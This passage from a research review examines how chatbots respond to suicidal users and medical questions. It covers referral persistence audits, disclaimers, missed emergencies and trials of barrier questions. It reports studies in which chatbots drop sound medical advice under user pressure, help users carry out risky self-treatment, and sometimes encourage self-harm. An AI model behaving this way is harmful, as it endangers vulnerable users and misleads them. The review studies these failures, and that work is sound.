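Neither result is a reliable rate. An hour-long interview will bring out annoyances that a person wouldn't report in a survey. The Belgian researchers recruited through LinkedIn, newspaper articles, lectures and a course for psychology students. Chatbots may also have changed between the two studies.

All of these studies also recruited people because they used chatbots for support, which could bias the results in either direction. People who followed a referral, found a good therapist and stopped using the chatbot are less likely to take part. So are people who were so offended by a referral that they gave up on chatbots, and nobody knows which group is larger.

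Small, self-selected samples are better for learning how harm might arise than how often it does. One credible account is enough to show that a flagged message can lead a person to censor himself, and a designer can look for ways to prevent that. Only a representative sample would show whether it happens to one user in ten or one in 10,000. A company would need that number to decide whether the harm outweighs the good that referrals do for people like the man who lived near the hospital.

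### The abrupt-refusal hypothesis

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that a chatbot might cause by ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons without any transition. They call the harm secondary because the protective measure causes it, not the person's original problem.

In Ni and Yang's account, a person confides in a chatbot that seems attentive and comes to feel safe with it. Then something the person writes triggers a safety rule, and a scripted message replaces the attentive voice. The person experiences this as rejection, feels ashamed or abandoned, becomes more distressed, and may afterwards be less willing to confide in chatbots or in people. Ni and Yang compare this to therapy, where ending treatment without preparation counts as abandonment. They accept that a chatbot is not a therapist,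 since it has no professional accountability and hasn't agreed on any goals with the user, but argue that the sense of attachment can be similar.

The idea is plausible, and several interviews fit it. An 18-year-old told Siddals and colleagues that being rejected by an AI after showing strong emotion was like losing the last chance to talk to anyone. But Ni and Yang present the idea as a viewpoint that needs testing, and their only new data is one anonymous social media post. They also rely on the interviews by Siddals and colleagues, including Anna's struggle to get empathy from her chatbot. Her conversation kept repeating itself rather than ending abruptly, so it is better evidence about persistence than about the harm Ni and Yang define.

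Two experiments have tested how people react to different refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) varied how often an AI refused and whether it explained why, in a study of about 600 people. People viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation. Frequency made no significant difference overall, although people with a strong need for definite answers disliked frequent refusals more. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. Both findings concern people's opinions of the AI, which don't show whether a refusal left anyone worse off.

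To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to randomly assign distressed users to different endings after similar conversations. One group might get an abrupt refusal, another might get the same refusal with an explanation and a gradual close, and a third might get a referral while the conversation continues. They would measure distress before and after, and again some weeks later, and record whether people sought help or confided in anyone. The hypothesis predicts that the abrupt group would do worst and that the difference would last, so a brief rise in irritation would not confirm it. If attachment is the cause, the difference should also be largest among people who had confided the most.

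The abrupt-refusal hypothesis does not cover repeated referrals. Adding a fourth group, whose chatbot repeats the referral each time a user declines it, would test their effect directly. If this group sought care less often than the group that received one referral and kept talking, that would be the first good evidence that repetition itself drives people away.

Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers cut off suicidal people at random. Researchers could instead start with people in mild distress, or ask a company that is introducing gentler refusals to give randomly chosen users the new version first. Everyone else would keep getting the existing refusals for a few weeks, so nobody would be treated worse because of the study.

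## How long do today's chatbots keep up their safety advice?

To see what current chatbots do after a user declines their advice, auditors can send the same scripted messages to many chatbots and record the replies. This avoids experimenting on distressed people.

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. They knew of no earlier audit in which the user refused a referral, so theirs is the best evidence on how long current chatbots keep up their safety advice.

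### A script that refuses ten times

The script opened with one of 15 statements of suicidal thoughts, adapted from a standard clinical scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed thoughts of suicide, and five expressed an intention to act. Each chatbot received every statement ten times, in separate conversations.

Once the chatbot made a referral, the scripted user turned it down with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". If the next reply still contained a referral, the user refused again in different words, up to ten times. This part of the conversation ended with the first reply that didn't contain a referral. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent a series of remarks about medieval history, regardless of what the chatbot replied.

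A separate language model checked each reply for a referral. Its instructions were to count doubtful cases as referrals, as well as even a passing mention that a crisis line is always available.

All 2,550 conversations contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the chatbot's first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a particular service, such as a crisis line. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept referring users who refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, dropping the referral at the first refusal in all but one or two of its 150 conversations. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped it at the first refusal at least half the time, while 27% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

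Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote nearly 1,500 replies to refusals, and no two were identical. But a user who has turned down the same suggestion nine times may not care that the tenth is worded differently.

### Dropping the referral but asking about safety

A chatbot can stop recommending outside help and still address the danger. In one conversation, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers for the US and the UK. When the user declined, it wrote "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and asked about the user's safety, but didn't recommend outside help again. Its persistence score for that conversation is zero, the same as if it had changed the subject.

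The figures below show the two behaviours separately for eight of the 17 chatbots. The referral columns are percentages of conversations, and the safety columns are percentages of replies.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety after a refusal | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% | 1% |
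| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 55% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 34% | 2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% | 23% |

Across all 17 chatbots, how long a chatbot kept repeating the referral was unrelated to how often it asked about safety after the subject changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7 repeated the referral but rarely asked how the user was. Claude Opus 5.5 often asked but rarely repeated the referral, and GPT-5.6 Luna did both often.

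The second column favors chatbots that stopped early. For Claude Opus 5.5, it covers about one reply per conversation, written right after the user had mentioned suicide, when a question about safety is most natural. GPT-5.6 Luna had to keep asking through an average of eight refusals to reach 97%. The model that coded these replies also used a loose definition of a safety question. It was instructed to count any question about the user's state, including what had happened or how they felt, so some of the questions it counted were probably ordinary sympathetic ones.

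The last two columns allow a fairer comparison because every chatbot received the same messages about medieval history. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest persistence score in the audit, but these columns show that it brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. It seems to have paused the referral rather than dropped it. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early, but it hardly ever returned to the referral.

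GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in nine out of ten replies to a user who wanted to talk about castles. Few clinicians would object to this if the user had said they intended to die that day. But someone who had expressed a vaguer wish not to wake up might find the repeated questions as wearing as a repeated referral, and the persistence score doesn't capture this kind of insistence.

Nepal and colleagues also report that chatbots that dropped the referral sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). This worries them because suicide prevention training teaches people to connect someone in crisis with help rather than become that help. The finding is plausible but rests on a difficult judgement. When four language models coded the same sample of replies, one labelled 35% of them as showing this behaviour and another 15%, and their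 rankings of which chatbots did it most only partly matched.

### Severity, obstacles and newer versions

Chatbots should persist more when the danger is greater, but these did so only slightly. A stated intention to act was associated with an average of 1.26 more refusals than a passive wish to be dead, while the choice of chatbot could change the number by nearly ten. Chatbots that always stopped at once, or never stopped, had little room to respond to severity, so the effect may be larger than average among the rest.

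Severity mattered more for whether chatbots returned to the referral later. They did so in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and 68% of those that began with a stated intention. After adjustment for differences between chatbots, the odds of returning to the referral were ten times as high in conversations that began with a stated intention.

The chatbots rarely asked users why they were refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) also asked what was stopping the user from getting it. The most persistent chatbots had the longest conversations and wrote a large share of those replies, so they count for more in that figure. The rate is still only about 3% when each of the 17 chatbots is weighted equally and replies that asked about obstacles without urging help are included. GLM 5.3 asked most often, in 12% of its replies to refusals, while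 GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 never asked.

Some replies guessed at an obstacle instead of asking, for example by mentioning that a crisis line is free and confidential. The 2.0% excludes these replies. A correct guess could help as much as a question, but reassuring a user about cost doesn't address their worry if they fear a visit from the police. Trials are needed to test whether barrier questions lead more people to get care, because an audit can only count the questions.

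Five of the chatbots came in an older and a newer version, and the newer one persisted less in all five pairs. Mean persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs. Both Claude pairs started close to zero, so they could fall only slightly. The Gemini Flash pair fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but part of that drop came from blank replies, which ended the count early. Without them, the scores were 10.00 and 9.75.

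The newer models consistently accept a refusal sooner than their predecessors, but they do not consistently give less safety advice. After refusals, GPT-6 Sol asked about safety as often as GPT-5.6 Sol had (97% of replies), and it was slightly more likely to repeat the referral after the change of subject (83% of conversations, up from 79%). Claude Opus 5.5 was also more likely to return to the referral than Claude Opus 5 (76%, up from 59%). GPT-6 Luna, however, asked about safety and repeated the referral less often than its predecessor after the change of subject. Nepal and colleagues could not tell why newer models accept refusals sooner, but companies may have responded to complaints about nagging.

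### What a scripted user leaves out

The audit used a scripted user, not a real person. This user never accepted a referral, never left and never got better or worse, so a score of 0.01 is neither good nor bad in itself. A real person might stay with Claude Opus 5.5, calm down and agree to call someone an hour later. The same person might have called on the fourth reminder from Gemini 3.7 Flash, or closed the chat after the second reminder, but the script rules out all of these outcomes.

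The results also depend heavily on how the user's refusal was worded. For chatbots that stopped at once, the whole persistence score comes from their reply to "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". That refusal is friendly and flattering, and gives the chatbot an easy way to continue. A user who wrote "I can't afford it" or "I tried them and they hung up" might get a very different reply. The scripted user had no age, history or circumstances and never named a practical obstacle, so the audit can't show how any of these chatbots would answer the woman with the tight chest.

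Nepal and colleagues tested the chatbots through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. Someone using the ChatGPT app may see a crisis banner that this audit couldn't record. The measurement seems sound, at least for persistence. The two language models used to identify referrals agreed on 98.6% of replies, and counting every referral that the first model might have missed changed no average by more than 0.21.

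Chatbots may also give worse first responses to real disclosures than in the audit, where the response was near-perfect but the opening message stated the danger plainly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which real users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user elsewhere in 56.4% of cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged self-harm or made it easier. The sample came from troubled conversations and doesn't represent users in general. But Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported similar findings from other research, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help.

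### Referrals and disclaimers in ordinary answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about their mental health aren't in crisis, but chatbots usually tell them to see a professional too. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent 41 language models 19 short case descriptions of conditions such as depression, insomnia and alcohol use disorder. They wrote three versions of each case, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the person affected, and followed each with one of five requests for advice. Of the 35,055 responses, 85% recommended consulting a professional.

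The advice depended on who seemed to be asking. Models recommended a professional in 95% of responses to patients and relatives, and in 66% of responses to clinicians describing the same symptoms. Because patients almost always get this recommendation, they can infer very little from it about how serious their problem is. A person with mild insomnia and a person with a first episode of schizophrenia could both expect to get it.

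The 85% may be somewhat too high, because a language model classified the responses. Human coders who checked a sample found the advice in 74% of the responses, while the model found it in 85%. The coders often disagreed with one another, since it isn't obvious whether "a doctor might prescribe..." counts as advice to see one.

Disclaimers were much rarer. Only 11% of responses stated that the chatbot was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice. Rates varied widely between models. 21 of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in about 90%.

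In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested successive generations of language models on 500 medical questions and found that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. They regard the decline as a loss of protection and want disclaimers adapted to each answer. The 11% comes from different questions and models, so it doesn't mean that disclaimers have returned.

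Current models have largely dropped disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor" but still tell users to see one. That seems reasonable if the referral is useful, but it can also take the place of information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, models named it in 92% of responses to clinicians and 18% of responses to patients. There are good reasons not to give patients a dose, but leaving out the drug's name is harder to defend, because a patient who knows it has something specific to ask the doctor about.

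Flathers and colleagues sent each question as a single message with no follow-up, so their audit measures how common referrals are but not whether chatbots keep repeating them as a conversation continues. A user who asks five follow-up questions might see the referral once or five times.

### Crisis messages in the wrong place

Mentioning a crisis line can be a mistake even when someone is in great distress. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the fear until it eases somewhat. The therapist expects distress and tries not to interrupt it. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had four language models respond to 250 moments from simulated sessions and three other models judge the replies.

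The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of them, Qwen 3.5 122B for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 2. In one example, a client was reliving a car accident. Gemini's reply reminded her that she was safe in the room, suggested a slow breath and then told her to contact emergency services or a crisis line if she couldn't manage. In a few dozen other cases, Gemini responded to a client's memory as if it were a present emergency. One reply told a client recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

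These 274 cases must be individual judges' verdicts rather than separate replies. They belong to a set of 866 cases in which a judge gave a reply the lowest score for therapeutic appropriateness. The four models wrote only 1,000 replies in all, and their average scores are far too high for 866 of those replies to have received the lowest score. A reply that all three judges scored lowest would therefore be counted three times.

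The judges also often disagreed. Their average scores for whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate ranged from 0.52 to 0.90. They disagreed partly about what the replies were for. Mentioning a crisis line is an intrusion in therapy, but it is a reasonable precaution when a general-purpose chatbot is replying to a person who describes terror and has no therapist present. Few people do exposure therapy with a chatbot, so the problem may be uncommon. Still, the low count for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that a model can recognise the setting and hold back.

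ChatGPT Health had the opposite problem of leaving out crisis messages. It can show a banner with a link to the US crisis line, separate from its written answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. One case described a 27-year-old thinking of a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk. Across the cases, the banner appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

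ChatGPT Health sometimes gave safety advice even when the banner was missing. In all 32 responses about the 27-year-old, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians who wrote the case considered acceptable. But a banner that depends on irrelevant details is worse than its average rate suggests, because neither the user nor the company can predict when it will appear.

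### Emergencies that chatbots miss

A chatbot can persist with a warning only if it gave one in the first place. The best-known evidence of missing warnings is the 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies in the same test of ChatGPT Health. That figure is based on four written cases, which ChatGPT Health answered by choosing a lettered option.

Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack, and the other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours on the grounds that he could still speak in full sentences. It didn't under-triage any of a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta. This suggests that it identified well-known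 emergencies but missed those that become obvious only as they get worse.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model, according to the medical magazine Pulse. The first objection has some support. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own asthma case to test other models, giving it to each model 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter but always recommended it in free answers. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with the forced choice and all 25 times with free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

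But when the same team used the four original emergency cases, free-text answers scored worse than letter answers. All the errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as too slow. That delay can matter in a severe asthma attack. The fairest reading is that 51.6% is an unreliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but that the true rate is not zero.

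Newer tests of free answers support this. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* reports under-triage rates of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1 on 50 high-risk breathing questions. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports similar rates of 10% to 22% for ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. In its crisis cases, the best of the three gave a complete response only 40% of the time. A reply can therefore pass an audit that checks for a referral but still leave out other things a person in crisis needs.

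One result from the ChatGPT Health test is directly relevant to the chest-tightness case. Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements about insurance, transport or work to some of the cases and found no significant effect on the recommended level of care. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that a chatbot recommends less urgent care merely because a user mentions an obstacle. But when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed more often in borderline cases (13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3%). About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within what physicians considered acceptable.

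### Sound advice that doesn't last

Single-message tests miss errors that appear only when the user keeps talking. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where the user had a serious condition, planned to treat it without a doctor and kept asking for help with medicines. Of 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 (61.4%) later included guidance that made the plan easier to carry out. The rate ranged from 24.4% to 96.2% across models.

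Two physicians checked a tenth of the conversations, and the automated labels matched their agreed verdict 94.3% of the time. "Unsafe" here means giving practical help with self-treatment, even if the same reply also urged the user to see a doctor. A chatbot could urge the user to see a doctor in every reply and still fail this test. Some of that help might even reduce harm for a user who won't see a doctor anyway, but the test doesn't measure this. The tested models are a generation or more behind those in the audit of refusals.

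Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, examined more closely what makes a chatbot change its advice. They wrote 450 cases about children, older adults and pets, in which a simulated caregiver asked what to do. In some conversations the caregiver only asked follow-up questions, while in others the caregiver also wanted a course of action that was worse for the patient. The conversations lasted up to five exchanges, and a language model judged when the advice first became inappropriate.

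Most models gave appropriate advice at first. In cases where Claude Sonnet 5 had answered a neutral question appropriately, it gave inappropriate advice 7.1% of the time when the caregiver's first message stated a preference for the worse option. This rate rose to 42.0% after one more message from the caregiver and to 70.2% after five exchanges. With neutral follow-up questions, it was about 19%. For every model in the comparison, the rate rose most at the second exchange, which is also when many chatbots in the audit of refusals dropped their referral.

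Inappropriate advice could mean too much care as well as too little. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 kept objecting to an acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was only spitting up, but offered it anyway. The judge accepted any clinically established alternative, so a chatbot could adapt its advice to the family's situation without failing. Two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations also found that chatbots changed their advice more when caregivers stated a preference. The caregivers were simulated, and no patient received the advice.

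When caregivers expressed fear, appealed to values or emphasised practical difficulties without asking for anything in particular, the rate of inappropriate advice rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The largest effect in every model came from combining practical difficulties with a request for the worse option. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 33.9% with the request alone and 65.2% with both. In a subset of cases about older adults, the effect was similar when patients asked for themselves, so it isn't limited to caregivers.

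This fits the finding that mentioning insurance or transport didn't make ChatGPT Health's advice less urgent. If the woman with the tight chest writes only that she can't afford the emergency department, the chatbot will probably still tell her to go. If she adds that she would rather lie down and see how she feels in the morning, she gives it a plan to agree with, and the risk that it accepts the delay is probably much higher.

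## What works better than saying it again?

When a user declines advice, an assistant can ask what is stopping them and respond to the answer. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues audited almost never did this. Two randomised trials have tested a similar approach with people who had suicidal thoughts or seemed to be in crisis, with differing results.

### Asking about obstacles on Koko

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users suggested more hopeful ways to see them. In August and September 2017, the app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Software, backed by human moderators, flagged 1,580 of them because a post suggested serious danger, and these users became the participants.

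A bot asked each user what was wrong and then showed a list of crisis services. In the control version, the app then carried on as usual. In the other version, the bot also asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" About a fifth answered "very likely", and the bot did not follow up with them. The rest saw a menu of five common reasons for avoiding crisis services and could tap any of them for a short reply. People who feared a visit from the police, for instance, could read that emergency services are sent out in fewer than 1% of cases. That fear was the second most common reason (42.5%), after "I just want to chat" (53.1%).

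The app later asked users whether they had tried any of the services, and half of those who replied did so more than 11 hours after seeing the list. In the group with the extra questions, 48.9% said they had, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23%.

But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up. If none of the others used a crisis service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. (The paper gives the ratio of these rates as 1.20, but it is about 1.27.) The answers are also hard to interpret. Among participants who had told the bot that it had misread their post and they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up still said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been hiding a crisis. Others may have counted opening a link as trying the service.

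### The Dutch trial

A Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, built its own version of the exercise. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% of test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that recruited 1,222 test-takers with severe suicidal thoughts in late 2022. It excluded people who said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Participants picked one of five reasons, or "other", for why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the website's standard advice, while the other group read a reply written for the reason they had chosen, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors.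 Everyone then chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

Among those who finished, 33.1% of the group with tailored replies pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the group with standard advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about four, so a gain as large as Koko's is unlikely. The tailored replies did more to raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later, which went from about 2.4 on a five-point scale in both groups to 2.78 with tailored replies and 2.55 with standard advice. The helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they called.

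Dropout was a problem here too, at 36.8% when the researchers had planned for 10%. It was somewhat higher with the tailored replies (39.5%) than with the standard advice (34.2%), perhaps because there was more to read, although this difference could also be chance. If nobody who dropped out pressed the helpline button, the rates of pressing it were 20% and 24%.

| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
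| Randomised people in the analysis | 1,580 flagged users | 1,222 test-takers |
| Control group | List of services, no questions | Question about obstacles, then standard advice |
| Other group | List, question about likelihood, menu of obstacles with replies | Question about obstacles, then a tailored reply |
| Outcome | Said hours later that they had tried a service | Pressed a button to reach the helpline |
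| Result (control, then other group) | 39.8% and 48.9% | 35.7% and 33.1% |
| Missing from these figures | 58.7% | 36.8% |

The advice given to the Dutch control group is the closest match in this research to the second reply in the chest-tightness case. These people gave a reason for not seeking help and received general advice that ignored it. They were no less likely to press the helpline button than people who received an answer to their reason. This casts doubt on the assumption that a tailored reply must work better, although reading one page of standard advice is milder than getting the same advice in reply after reply.

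### Why the results differ

The most interesting explanation is that asking people about their plans and obstacles helps in itself. On Koko, only one group was asked, so the trial tested the questions and the replies together. In the Dutch trial, both groups were asked, so it tested only the replies. The Koko trial found an effect and the Dutch trial didn't, as we would expect if being asked is what helps. Which obstacles Koko users read about, and how many, also made no detectable difference.

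In the Dutch trial, about a third of the people in both groups pressed the helpline button, whereas fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers visit the contact page. The rate was higher even though the trial had excluded the keenest people, and it is still 22% if every dropout is counted as not pressing the button. The question may have contributed to the increase, but these people had also volunteered for a study and had two buttons to choose from on the last page, which may be enough to explain it.

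The outcomes also differ. Koko's follow-up might record a call to a helpline made the next morning, which the Dutch button could not. But Koko's participants had reason to give answers that made them look good, especially those the bot had just asked to be honest about their intentions. More than half never answered, so a modest difference in who replied could have produced the whole effect.

The two exercises also dealt with different obstacles. Koko's designers left out users' belief that they weren't in danger and could cope alone, because the designers couldn't know that it was mistaken and feared that contradicting it would put people off. The Dutch version included "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which was the most common answer, chosen by 27% of those who finished. A few sentences can correct a false belief about the police, but they are less likely to change someone's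 view of how ill they are.

In the trial's protocol, published under the same main title, van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) describe a pilot in which the Dutch team analysed the obstacles that 1,083 people with severe suicidal thoughts had written about. The most common, with 259 mentions, was that talking to a counsellor wouldn't work. The team also avoided pressure, with wording such as "We respect your decision, of course". Poor preparation or a pushy tone therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

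To separate these explanations, a trial would need a third group that gets the standard advice without being asked a question. Until someone runs that trial, the evidence for asking is promising but limited, and the evidence for prepared answers is even weaker.

### Repeating the exercise

An exercise that helps once may not help every day. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted the Koko exercise for 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For two weeks, participants answered six short surveys a day on their phones. If someone reported more than minimal intent to kill themselves, the phone immediately offered the exercise, but no more than once a day.

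It did so 221 times, to 36 people. They opened it and responded 87% of the time, often skipping parts. An hour later, they received a survey on whether they had used a crisis service. In the 165 completed surveys, nobody reported using one. The most common reasons they gave were that it wouldn't help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%).

There was no control group, so the result doesn't show that the exercise failed to raise use. Nearly 40% of Koko's control group reported using a service without any exercise. The gap between 40% and zero must therefore come mostly from differences in the participants and in how the researchers measured use. An hour is a short time, and the participants had reason to be sceptical. A third had called a crisis line before and rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average.

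A prepared reply can correct a misconception about crisis lines, but these people were judging from experience. So was Anna, who told Siddals and colleagues that a crisis line hadn't helped her. For someone like her, suggesting a different kind of help may be more useful than describing crisis lines better.

People were unenthusiastic about the exercise from the start. Of the 35 who responded to it at least once, 19 skipped its opening question the first time, and none said they were very likely to use a service. Coppersmith and colleagues suspect that people grew used to seeing the same messages, which may also have happened.

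The study also gives a reason for caution about the Dutch trial's button. Participants could open a list of crisis services at any time, and they chose one to read about on 199 occasions. In their daily surveys, they reported using a crisis resource only three times, and one of those was group therapy. They missed about a third of the surveys, so the true number may be higher, but reading about a service clearly doesn't mean that someone will contact it.

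### Letting people make the case themselves

Motivational interviewing, a counselling method, is more flexible than a menu of obstacles. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for people who are unsure whether to change, at first mainly problem drinkers. The counsellor asks an open question, then reflects the answer by restating it, often with a guess at the feeling behind it. When the person mentions a reason for changing, the counsellor asks to hear more about it. The counsellor asks permission before giving information, and afterwards asks what the person makes of it.

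The idea is that people who are unsure about changing already know the arguments for and against it. If a counsellor argues for change, they tend to argue against it, and become more convinced by their own arguments as they speak. So the counsellor tries to get them to give the reasons for change themselves.

An assistant might write to the woman whose chest is tight, "You were worried enough to ask about this, and now you're worried about the bill too. What made you decide to ask tonight?" She might answer that her father had a heart attack at her age. That is her own reason for going to hospital, and a better one than the assistant could have offered. But if she already wants to go and can't pay, exploring her motivation wastes time she may not have.

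A small experiment from 1993 supports the warning against arguing. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with a more empathetic one, or a waiting list. Those with a confrontational counsellor resisted more during the sessions. The two styles did not differ overall in how much people drank afterwards, although clients whose counsellors confronted them more were drinking more a year later. This last result is only a correlation, and stubborn clients may have provoked the confrontation, so the evidence that arguments cause harm is weaker than the evidence that confrontation causes arguments.

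Training crisis counsellors in motivational interviewing has been disappointing so far. The Dutch helpline behind the obstacles trial also trained some of its chat counsellors in the method, in a study by Janssen and colleagues that Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*. Among 756 users, suicidal thoughts eased during chats with both trained and untrained counsellors, with no significant difference between them. The study wasn't randomised and didn't measure whether people sought further care. Good crisis counsellors may also have already been listening and reflecting, which would leave the training little to add.

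Language models can at least imitate motivational interviewing. Mahmood and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that used this method with smokers and tested it on 106 people. A week after the conversation, participants' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no comparison group, and greater confidence doesn't necessarily lead to quitting. The result also may not apply to emergencies such as a possible heart attack, when people don't have the time to reconsider that smokers do.

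### What laypeople learn to do

Suicide prevention organisations have long taught teachers, colleagues and neighbours to persuade someone to accept help. These helpers are called gatekeepers because a person in trouble often meets them before any professional. One widely used course, QPR, is named after its three steps: question, persuade and refer. Trainees learn to ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, and to listen without rushing to fix the problem. They then ask for a small commitment, such as "Will you let me help you get some help?" The best referral is to take the person to the appointment, and the weakest is to give them a phone number.

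A chatbot can do the first two steps, but it can't take the user anywhere. It can help in smaller ways, such as finding the address of a place that is open now or drafting a message to the user's sister. Most chatbot referrals are more like giving someone a phone number.

Courses like this reliably improve trainees' knowledge and confidence, but it is less clear that more people get help as a result. A trial that Wyman and colleagues published in 2008 randomly assigned 32 American schools to train their staff in QPR immediately or later. Training raised knowledge and confidence, but conversations about suicide increased mainly for staff who had already been having them. A more recent review, which Spahn and colleagues mention, did find changes in what trained people do, such as how often they step in. Researchers have studied much less whether the other person then accepts help.

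Gould and colleagues had observers listen to 1,507 calls to the US suicide lifeline while it was introducing a more intensive counsellor training course called ASIST. Callers who reached an ASIST-trained counsellor were less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed, and more hopeful, by the end of the call. In a separate study of 376 callers, Gould's team found that 44% of suicidal or crisis callers who had been referred to mental health care later used it. Callers with health insurance were more likely to do so, and callers named cost as one of the obstacles.

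That 44% is a useful benchmark for chatbots. These callers had sought out a helpline and talked to a person, yet more than half didn't take up the referral. A chatbot that asked excellent questions might do no better, particularly if the obstacle is money.

### Questions people will answer

A barrier question is useful only if people answer it. Researchers at Google studied a related kind of question, in which a chatbot asks for more detail about a health problem before or while answering. Their paper, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), reports four studies with 163 people, who all asked about their own health.

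In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked several questions before answering over one that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In the second study, however, only one person directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot's replies were long and the questions were easy to miss, and one participant thought they were "rhetorical questions". The third study put the questions in a separate column from the answer. Six of the 12 participants preferred this layout and four preferred a single column.

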